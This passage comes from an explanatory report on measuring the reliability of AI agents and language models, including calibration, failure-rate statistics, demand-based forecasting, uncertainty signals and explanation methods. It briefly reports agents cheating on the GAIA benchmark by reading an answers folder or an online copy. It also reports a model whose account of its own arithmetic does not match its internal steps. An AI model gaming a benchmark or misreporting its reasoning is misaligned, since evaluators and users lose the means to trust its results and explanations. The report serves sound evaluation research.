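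The other consistency measures cover whether the agent takes the same kinds of action each time, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. A brainstorming tool is meant to produce varied output, so the researchers let users drop measures that don't suit the application.

Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

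The tester can reword the request, change the format of the data (for example, writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM) or make the agent's software tools fail. The score is the agent's accuracy after the change divided by its normal accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% of tasks right normally and 72% after rewording scores 0.9. Because the score compares averages, it is still 1 if rewording makes the agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed. An auditor should therefore also ask how many individual results changed.

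Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the breach is:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity}$$

A minor breach has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. One agent broke a rule in 6% of its tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, and still scored 0.97 for safety. The overall reliability score is the average of the other three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging it in would make an agent look fine even if it behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

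### Scoring an agent's confidence

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. They chose this method because people who use commercial models through a standard interface usually can't see the model's internal calculations. The researchers used three scores to compare the ratings with the results.

Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and actual success. The tester sorts outputs into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap in each band and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more outputs:

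$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of outputs in band $b$ and $N$ is the total. Princeton uses ten bands of equal width.

AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

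The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination make it worse.

Suppose a tool processes ten benefit claims. It reports 90% confidence on five and gets four of them right, then reports 60% on the other five and gets three right. Another tool reports 70% on all ten and also gets seven right.

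| | Confidence of 90% or 60% | Always 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.210 |

The tool that always gives 70% has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help a caseworker decide which claims to check. The other tool's confidence helps a little, yet the two Brier scores are almost the same. An agency that wants to send doubtful claims to a person should therefore ask for the AUROC. The agency can even use a tool with very poor calibration, as long as the tool's wrong answers get lower confidence than its right ones.

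Rabanser and colleagues subtract the calibration error and the Brier score each from 1, so that higher is better. They use the reversed Brier score as the measure of the agent's overall predictability.

### What the fifteen models showed

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant. Answering them may require web searches, documents or calculations, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

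Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team used GPT-4o to write five versions of each request in the style of a hurried customer, with typos and abbreviations. It also changed data formats and injected faults, such as timeouts, into 20% of tool calls. Before the final version, the team had to stop agents from cheating on GAIA. The agents had access to a folder containing the answers, and in many cases they went straight to an online copy of the benchmark.

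Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's.

Discrimination, or how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, generally improved on τ-bench, but from a very low level. For most models, stated confidence on that benchmark still identified correct results no better than chance. On GAIA, most models showed some discrimination, but newer models did no better than older ones, and a few did worse.

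Some of the agents on Princeton's leaderboard, which covers both benchmarks, show how little accuracy reveals about the rest:

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | 1 − calibration error | AUROC | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Lowest outcome consistency | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
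| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The most accurate agent's confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.54, so using them to decide which results to check would be hardly better than picking at random. The least accurate agent scored well on outcome consistency largely because it kept failing.

On the published figures, 12 of the 15 agents scored worse than they would have by giving their own overall success rate as their confidence on every task. An agent that did this would have a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is its success rate. With 80% accuracy that is 0.16, or 0.84 after the reversal. The most accurate agent scored 0.81. The agents' ratings may still help to rank results where the AUROC is well above 0.5, but the percentages are not reliable estimates of the chance of success.

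The agents also remained sensitive to wording. Across the 15 agents, robustness to rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, while most agents scored close to 1 when Rabanser and colleagues changed data formats or injected faults. They find it odd that agents handle real technical failures but do worse when a request is paraphrased. However, the fault test was mild. In the published outline of the code, the test software itself retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten remains after these retries, so the agent has to deal with a failure on roughly 2% of its calls.

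### Is reliability just accuracy under another name?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy unless a model is perfectly accurate, and current models are far from that on realistic tasks. A model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, and it could safely claim to be certain every time, so separate measures would be redundant. Their data support the argument, because two agents on the leaderboard both had an accuracy of about 50% but differed in reliability. One scored 0.55 on outcome consistency and 0.96 on rewording, while the other scored 0.67 and 0.87.

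The objection applies more strongly to some of the formulas. An agent with accuracy $a$ can't score below $(2a-1)^2$ on outcome consistency, so at 95% accuracy it gets at least 0.81, however erratic its errors are. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always reports 100% confidence gets 0.95 for predictability. Both scores rise automatically with accuracy. AUROC doesn't, so it is more useful for comparing two good tools, such as the benefits agency's tools A and B, which both get 95% of claims right.

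The headline finding also depends partly on the scale. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and every agent scored at least 0.84 on it, which left little room to rise. The slow progress on discrimination is real, but the gap between the accuracy and reliability trends is a poor measure of how far reliability lags.

The researchers list other limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and relied on a language model to spot rule violations. Another team could reasonably choose different measures. Running the models at temperature zero may also have made them look steadier than they would be in normal use.

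Sample size also limits the results. τ-bench contributed only 26 tasks, so an agent that passed all 26 could still have a failure rate above 10%.

### How many clean cases a claim needs

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't use this definition, because a general-purpose agent has no agreed list of failures or operating conditions. A benefits agency with one narrow tool is better placed to use it, because the agency can write down what counts as a wrong decision, test the tool on the mix of claims it receives, and record the exact set-up.

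Suppose the agency tests a random sample of $n$ claims and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a tool gets through 300 test cases without a failure, the test supports a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. A tool that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty.

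If the test turns up a failure or two, the same claim needs more cases. The figures below are rounded up slightly:

| Claimed failure rate | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| Below 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

The amount of testing needed rises quickly for severe harms. Test flights alone could not show that an aircraft meets the US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, because that would take about three billion flight hours without such an error.

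The agency has to fix the number of cases in advance. The result no longer supports the 1% claim if a supplier keeps testing until it gets a clean run of 300, or if it corrects the failures and repeats the same 300 cases instead of testing the corrected tool on new ones.

A low failure rate can still produce frequent errors in a busy office. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues base their definition of reliability on this.

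 In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), they define it as the chance that a model gets through the next $n$ tasks, drawn from a stated mix, without a failure. If each task succeeds with probability $\theta$, that chance is

$$R(n) = \theta^n$$

With a 1% failure rate, the chance of 100 successes in a row is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so an office that processes 100 claims a day would make at least one error on nearly two days out of three. For a 95% chance of an error-free day, the failure rate has to be about 1 in 2,000, and the office would need about 5,800 test cases without a failure to support that rate.

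The overall rate can also hide a higher failure rate in one type of case. If only 30 of the 300 clean cases involved foreign income, the agency can claim only a failure rate below about 10% for those cases. To claim 1% for them, it would need 300 clean foreign-income cases.

### What the sums assume

This arithmetic works only if the cases are independent. Running 60 claims five times each does not produce 300 independent cases. If repeated runs always agree, the repeats add no information, and a test with no failures supports a failure rate below 5% rather than 1%. Tasks can also affect each other when a system remembers earlier work. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, which excludes agents that carry memory between tasks.

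The test cases must also resemble the cases the tool will be used on. This is hard to maintain after launch, because agencies tend to check the cases that worry them. Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to check a random sample of the rest and giving more weight to results from cases that were less likely to be checked. Suppose an agency checks all 100 of its foreign-income claims and finds 50 errors, then checks a random tenth of its other 900 claims and finds two. The raw error rate among checked claims is 52 out of 190, or 27%. But each of the two errors in the random sample represents about ten among the 900 claims, so the estimate for all 1,000 claims is 70 errors, or 7%.

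A test result also depends on accurate marking. In the toy-block experiment, GPT-4 as judge caught only seven of 45 invalid plans. If a judge that missed failures at the same rate marked 300 cases and reported none, the result would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%. Having a specialist re-mark a sample would show how much the judge misses.

### Combining evidence from different kinds of case

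Few agencies can test 300 cases of every kind. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues address this by sharing evidence between related tasks. They group tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divide each domain into narrower subdomains. Results in one subdomain inform the reliability estimates for others in the same domain, but not for those in other domains.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how this works. Suppose a tool gets $C$ of $N$ test cases right. Experience with related tasks suggests a success rate of $\mu$, and the assessor gives that experience the weight of $\nu$ cases. The estimated success rate is

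$$\frac{C + \mu\nu}{N + \nu}$$

so the outside evidence counts as $\nu$ extra test cases. The full method also revises $\mu$ and $\nu$ in the light of the results from the whole domain.

Experts may disagree about $\mu$ and $\nu$, so the method uses a range for each and reports a range for the answer. This is the "imprecise probability" in the paper's title. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor expects a success rate between 80% and 90% and gives that belief the weight of 30 to 100 cases. If the tool then gets 19 of 20 cases right, the simplified formula gives an estimate between 83% and 92%. If it gets 1,900 of 2,000 right, the range shrinks to between 94.3% and 94.9%, because the test results now far outweigh the assessor's belief.

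Reviewers should check such ranges by hand where they can. The paper introduces the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten. It gives a range of 0.31 to 0.38 for the chance of heads, but its listed starting assumptions allow anything from 0.29 to 0.43.

The method weights each subdomain by its share of real use to get a figure for the whole domain. The researchers had no records of real use, so they based the weights on the sizes of the benchmarks. Their results therefore illustrate the method but can't support a claim about any particular office.

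Sharing evidence between subdomains is risky when they differ. In the study, two reading tests belong to the same domain, yet GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. Ren and colleagues found a similar spread between prediction tasks built on the same data. The method can detect that subdomains differ and share less evidence between them, but a domain with only two subdomains provides little data for this. With tool A, evidence from 900 easy claims could make the foreign-income claims look much safer than they are. An auditor who receives a combined estimate should also ask for each subdomain's result and the number of cases behind it.

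### When a test result lapses

A test result describes one version of a system and one mix of cases. The version can change when the provider updates the model or a manager edits its instructions. The mix can change even if the software stays the same, for instance when a new benefit attracts claimants whose paperwork differs. Pan and colleagues call for new tests after such changes, and also after changes to the documents that a system retrieves. Changes to these documents are easy to overlook because staff may update them every week.

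Samani and Atkeson advise recording every change, because several often happen together. When one team moved an LLM system that controlled 3D printing to a new printer, the documentation given to the system also changed, so it is hard to tell what caused any shift in performance.

Some changes come without notice. One way to handle this is to give older results less weight, but that limits how strong a claim can get. If each result counts 1% less than the one after it, the whole record counts as at most about 100 cases, however long the agency keeps it. By the $3/n$ rule, 100 cases without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3%.

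Frequent updates cause the same problem. Suppose an agency handles 1,000 claims a month and checks every one, while its provider replaces the model monthly. Even if it finds no errors, the agency can never support a failure rate below 0.3% for the current version from that version's record alone. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would need to keep the same version for 30 months. It could count results from earlier versions only by assuming that the new model fails no more often than the old one, which is what a retest is supposed to check.

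## Can success or failure be forecast for an individual case?

A failure rate describes a group of cases, but a benefits agency also wants to know which new claims its model will get wrong, so that a caseworker can handle those and leave the rest to the model. The agency can make this forecast before the model answers, using the claim alone, or afterwards, using signs in the output such as low confidence. An early forecast avoids the cost of running the model on claims that will go to a caseworker, while a later one can draw on more information.

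### Scoring what a case demands

The most developed forecasting method is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which rates questions and models on the same scales (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*).

ADeLe gives every question a score from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, including one for applied fields such as medicine and law. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate number gives the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

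A written rubric describes each level of a scale and gives three examples. One question might be where Sally will look for her marble, which she left in a basket, if she doesn't know that Anne has moved it to a box. This could score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in a thousand at level 4, but the researchers haven't calibrated the scales against real test-takers.

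GPT-4o does the scoring because people would take far too long. To check it, five of the paper's authors scored a sample of 900 questions, with three people on each, and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. Agreement between GPT-4o's scores and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. People who had not worked on the project might agree less.

### From demands to a forecast

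The next step is to run a model on a large set of scored questions and find its ability on each scale. For each scale, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is higher, and fit a curve showing how the success rate falls as that demand rises. The model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B's ability on knowledge of natural sciences was 4.3. Its average score on those questions was 62%, and adding many more of the hardest ones would have pushed the average below 40% but left its ability at 4.3. An ability score therefore depends much less on the test designer's mix of questions than an average does.

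Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the preprint of the same work, show the idea with just four scales. A model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2), and a question has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). Subtracting the demands from the abilities gives

$$(1,2,4,2) - (0,4,1,0) = (1,-2,3,2)$$

The model falls two levels short on the second scale, so the forecast is failure. Its large surplus on the third scale doesn't make up for that. Raising the second ability to 4 would only bring the chance of success to about even, because an ability is the level at which the model fails half the time.

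The published forecasts came from an assessor, a separate program that estimates whether a model will succeed on a particular question, rather than from this subtraction. The researchers trained one assessor per model, using a random forest, which averages the results of many simple decision trees. Each assessor learned from the 19 numbers for each question and the record of which questions the model had got right. It didn't use the ability profile. Good forecasts are therefore evidence that the demand scores are informative, but only weak evidence that a particular missing ability caused a particular failure. The preprint calls these explanations causal, but the researchers did not change an ability and observe the result in the forecasting tests.

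### How good the forecasts were

The test covered 15 models, from small early ones to OpenAI's o1, and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared their assessor with two others. One used word embeddings, which turn a question's words into lists of numbers. The other was a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that they retrained to predict success from the full text of the question.

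In the table, the first figure is the AUROC and the figure in brackets is the calibration error. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions came from | Demand scores | Word embeddings | Retrained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

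On familiar tasks, the retrained Llama ranked questions as well as the demand scores did. The demand scores did better on new material, and the embeddings did no better than chance on benchmarks left out of training. Once GPT-4o had scored the questions, training an assessor on the demand scores took about four seconds on a laptop processor, while retraining Llama took 300 hours on a specialised chip.

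Models differed in how far AUROC fell on new benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. For GPT-4o, it fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83, but for o1, the strongest model in the study, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language account of the research, reports that the method is about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks, which measures how well the forecasts ranked right answers above wrong ones, not the share of forecasts that were correct.

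The agency also can't assume it would get the same AUROC on its own claims. The questions ranged from date arithmetic, where GPT-4o got 98.9% right, to chemistry, where it got 27.2%. An assessor can get a high AUROC on such a mixture just by identifying the harder subjects. For example, if a model gets 95% of one set of questions right and 35% of another set of the same size, an assessor that scores answers only by which set the question came from has an AUROC of 0.83, yet it can't separate right from wrong answers within either set. An agency whose claims are all of one kind needs the AUROC for that kind.

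### What ADeLe leaves out

The researchers began with 21,996 questions and removed more than a quarter. At the last stage, they dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because two LLM graders did not reach the same clear verdict on GPT-4o's answer. This was sensible for testing the method, but real casework includes disputed answers, which may be the hardest to forecast.

All the questions were text with a single checkable answer. The study didn't cover long agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps and an early mistake can make later steps fail. It also had no real users. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people often left out symptoms, so an assessor that scored the doctors' full description would have made its forecast for a different question from the one the chatbot received.

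The scales also have few questions at the highest levels. Since o1 already answered 84% of the set correctly, newer models would probably give an assessor few failures to learn from. The researchers plan to add harder questions.

An agency could still use the approach by scoring a few thousand of its own past cases on the scales and training an assessor on the tool's results. It may not need all the scales, since six of them forecast success about as well as the full set in the preprint.

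### Asking the model before it answers

Another way to get a forecast, which takes fewer resources, is to ask the model whether it can handle the question. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had small open models choose between solving a problem themselves and passing it to a stronger system. Without special training, most chose badly, usually by attempting problems they couldn't solve.

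Training improved the models' choices, but the simplest kind damaged their ability to solve problems. When the researchers taught Qwen3-4B to give the right choice on mathematics problems, it kept only 13% of its original ability to solve them. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for good choices, raised the quality of those choices from 0.51 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with no loss of ability. On science questions the improvement was smaller, from 0.42 to 0.64.

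One of the less successful versions shows why an agency should look at individual decisions. It chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems itself, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But it often chose the wrong ones, and only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with 81.8% if it had always chosen to solve the problem.

The definition of "can solve" was also lenient. In mathematics, a model needed only one correct answer in five attempts, so a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would pass 67% of the time. For a drug dose, the agency would have to train and test the model against a much stricter definition.

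### Confidence, stated or calculated

Once the model has answered, the simplest signal of whether it is right is the confidence it states. Rabanser and colleagues found that this was often close to useless for agents, and it does no better on ordinary questions in newer tests. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tested 16 models on six benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, facts and programming. The average AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.49 and 0.54 on every benchmark, where 0.5 is chance. On a set of short factual questions, stated confidence differed from the actual success rate by an average of 78 percentage points.

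Token probabilities avoid asking the model for its opinion. The model has already calculated a probability for each token it wrote, and a common score averages their logarithms over an answer of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

Some methods score an answer by its lowest token probability, since one doubtful token may be the drug dose. Many commercial services don't release token probabilities, so a deployer may have to ask for access in the contract.

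A high probability means that the model was likely to write those words, not that they are true. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested what happens when a model reads something false. They took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had a language model rewrite the passages to include plausible errors. Three small open models then answered each question 15 times with no passage, with the correct passage and with the false one.

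The researchers calculated uncertainty from the raw token scores, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$\text{uncertainty} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}$$

Here $a_k$ is the score of the $k$-th most likely token and $K$ is the number of tokens considered, so higher scores mean lower uncertainty. False passages led the models to give consistently wrong answers to many questions. These wrong answers had low uncertainty even on questions the models had mostly answered correctly without a passage. In one example, a model was given a passage in which "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election. It named him as president, with higher token scores than it had given its answer without the passage.

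This is a serious problem for systems that retrieve documents. If the maintenance assistant described by Pan and colleagues retrieves an outdated procedure, its token probabilities may well be high because it is copying the document accurately. The agency would need to check the document's date, because no confidence score can show whether the procedure is current.

### Comparing repeated answers

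Token probabilities also react to harmless changes of wording. A model that is sure of a dose may divide its probability between "5 mg once a day" and "one 5 mg tablet daily", so neither sentence looks very likely. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, deals with this by comparing meanings. The tester asks the same question several times, and another model groups the answers that imply each other. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, then

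$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

If ten answers all mean 5 mg, the result is 0, even if they are worded differently. If seven mean 5 mg and three mean 50 mg, the result is 0.61. If all ten have different meanings, the result is 2.30.

When the possible answers are short or fixed, the tester can simply count them. Self-consistency is the share of answers that match the most common one:

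$$C = \frac{n_{\text{most common}}}{K}$$

where $K$ is now the number of answers.

These methods take more computation because the model has to answer several times, and this doesn't always improve the forecast much. On Yang and colleagues' mathematics test, self-consistency over five answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy scored 0.75, on the same scale as before. The lowest token probability from a single answer scored 0.76.

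Repetition is also limited because all the answers come from the same model reading the same text. If the model has a 95% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, about 48 of 50 attempts will repeat it. The test estimates what the model tends to write, and a memorised error or a misleading document will affect every attempt.

### How often agreement is wrong

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often this happens. Fifty-three graduate students ran models from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family on difficult science and mathematics questions and collected 50 answers to each, 265,000 in total. Ding counted a result as correct if the most common answer was right.

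Agreement did carry some information. Its rank correlation with correctness, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, was positive for every model and test but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The table gives the results for the science questions, which had four options each:

| Model | Wrong overall | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
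| gpt-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, asked to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model's answers were the most consistent, but keeping only those with high agreement lowered the error rate by just four percentage points. On 28% of the distinct questions, every student who ran gpt-4.1 got a confidently wrong result, so rerunning the test would not have exposed those errors.

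The gpt-4.1 models date from 2025, and Ding tested step-by-step reasoning only on the mini version, where it reduced the errors. The 48% figure is therefore a poor guide to a current model that reasons at length. But in a smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, the strongest model was also overconfident.

Wu and colleagues got better results from self-consistency on some tests, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86 on open questions in arithmetic, facts and programming, but only 0.64 and 0.58 on the two multiple-choice tests. Ding's correlations were also higher on mathematics questions, which could have any answer from 0 to 999, than on four-option science questions. One likely reason is that wrong answers coincide more easily when there are few to choose from. Ding also found that part of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions. The tests also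 differed in subject and difficulty, so these results don't prove that the number of possible answers caused the difference. Still, an agency whose tool answers only "grant" or "refuse" should expect agreement to be a weaker signal than it is for open questions.

Changing the context can expose some errors that plain repetition misses. Wu and colleagues put an irrelevant sentence in front of each question, such as one about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to a palace. They collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 to the altered versions, then measured how much the answers shifted. This raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.92 on arithmetic, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 on multiple-choice statistics questions.

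A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10 claims. If they share half their errors and give the same wrong answer each time, they will agree on 50 wrong answers. Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, even though they come from different companies.

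### What an agency gains by abstaining

An imperfect signal can still be useful for abstention, which means passing doubtful cases to a person. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs and 100 are wrong. The agency sends the 200 with the lowest confidence to a caseworker, and these include 70 of the errors. The 800 outputs that go through contain the other 30 errors, so their error rate is 3.75% instead of 10%.

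The result depends on how well the signal ranks the outputs. The figures below assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width. Real scores won't fit this exactly, but it shows the scale of the effect:

| AUROC of the signal | Errors among the 200 sent to a person | Error rate in the other 800 | Outputs to send to find 70 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 70 | 3.75% | 200 |
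| 0.75 | 50 | 6.25% | 370 |
| 0.54 | 24 | 9.5% | 650 |
| 0.50 (chance) | 20 | 10% | 700 |

ADeLe's assessor achieved an AUROC of about 0.75 on new benchmarks, and at that level the agency's checks still remove a useful share of the errors. The most accurate agent on Princeton's leaderboard had an AUROC of 0.54. At that level, the agency pays for 200 checks and the remaining outputs are hardly safer than before.

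The caseworker also has to notice the errors. If the 200 outputs include 70 errors and the caseworker corrects 60% of them, 28 remain. Together with the 30 that went through unchecked, that leaves 58 wrong decisions in 1,000.

An auditor can ask the supplier for a risk–coverage curve, which shows how the error rate among outputs accepted without human review changes with the share of outputs sent to a person. The agency should choose its cut-off for review on one set of cases and test it on another, because a cut-off chosen to suit 1,000 past claims will look better on those claims than on new ones.

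### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods are statistical procedures for choosing such a cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the agency wants no more than 4% of all outputs to go through unchecked and be wrong. It takes $n$ past cases with known answers and counts the number of errors, $k$, that a given cut-off would have let through. It then picks the least strict cut-off that satisfies

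$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le 0.04$$

With 1,000 past cases, this allows up to 39 errors. The chance that a new output will be wrong and still go through is then at most 4%, averaged over the possible samples of past cases. The 4% is a share of all outputs, so if 800 in every 1,000 go through, up to 5% of those 800 could be wrong.

Another version gives a list of possible answers instead of one. For each of 1,000 past claims, the agency records the tool's score for how badly the correct benefit category fits. It uses the 901st lowest score as its cut-off. For a new claim, it lists every category that scores no higher than the cut-off, and the list will include the correct category at least 90% of the time. The agency might let claims with only one listed category go through, but those can be wrong more than 10% of the time. For example, if 800 of 1,000 claims have one listed category, and all 100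 lists that omit the correct category are among them, 12.5% of the 800 are wrong.

These guarantees hold for any model and any confidence signal, however poor. A bad signal makes the procedure less useful, because the agency has to send more cases to a person or deal with longer lists.

The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the data would be equally likely wherever the new case had appeared among the past cases. Random draws from one steady stream of claims meet this condition, but a sample that staff chose because the claims looked worrying does not. The guarantee can also fail after the provider updates the model or a new benefit brings in different claimants. The agency then needs a fresh set of marked cases.

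Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across all cases. If foreign-income claims make up a tenth of the total, a tool could get 40% of them wrong with high confidence, make no other errors and still meet the 4% limit. To protect those claimants, the agency has to set a separate cut-off for foreign-income claims, using enough marked cases of that kind.

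## What kinds of explanation exist for why a model gave an answer?

An agency can use confidence scores to pick out doubtful outputs without knowing why the model gets them wrong. But the reason matters once conditions change, as in the example of tool A and the dropped currency column. Researchers look for such reasons in four main ways, which differ in how much of the model's internal workings they examine.

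Suppose someone asks a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), where it belongs to a person about whom the model has no information. A good answer is "I don't know", but a hallucinating model might answer "chess". Each kind of explanation makes a different claim about that answer:

| Kind of explanation | What it might claim | Result that would refute it |
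|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | The surname had the most influence on the answer | Changing the surname makes no difference |
| Written reasoning | The model reached "chess" by the steps it wrote down | Changing the steps makes no difference, or something they don't mention changes the answer |
| Features | A pattern in the activations marked the name as familiar | Adding or removing the pattern makes no difference |
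| Circuits | That pattern switched off the components that normally produce "I don't know" | Those components stay just as active when the pattern is present |

### Input attribution

Input attribution gives each word of the input a number for its influence on the output. The simplest method deletes one word at a time:

$$\text{influence of word } i = s(x) - s(x \text{ without word } i)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $s$ is the probability that the model gives to "chess".

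Deleting one part of the text at a time fails when either of two parts is enough to produce the answer. Suppose the question calls Batkin "a grandmaster and Olympiad winner", and the model gives "chess" a probability of 5% with neither description and 90% with either or both. Deleting one description changes nothing, so each scores zero, although deleting both lowers the probability to 5%. Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by adding the parts in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the probability. Whichever description comes first adds 85 percentage points and the other adds nothing, so each scores 42.5.

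Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of words, and a 20-word question has more than a million combinations. Popular tools therefore use approximations. SHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations, and LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input.

An auditor can test an attribution by deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the answer changes more than when random words are deleted. The auditor also has to allow for answers that change between identical runs.

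Even a correct attribution reveals little about why a model hallucinates. If the question were about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the surname would probably score highest too, even though that answer, unlike the one about Batkin, would be based on facts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution methods as a way to study why a model made one particular decision, rather than how it solves a whole class of problems. It also warns that a related shortcut, displaying the weights a model uses to combine information from different words (its attention patterns), is often misleading.

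### The model's own written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. The model writes it one token at a time, like any other text, so nothing guarantees that it matches the calculation behind the answer.

Anthropic found that Claude's explanation of how it does simple sums does not match the steps it uses internally. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimates the total while another works out the last digit. If a user then asks how it got the correct answer, 95, the model describes the school method of carrying the one.

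Researchers usually measure the faithfulness of a chain of thought by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

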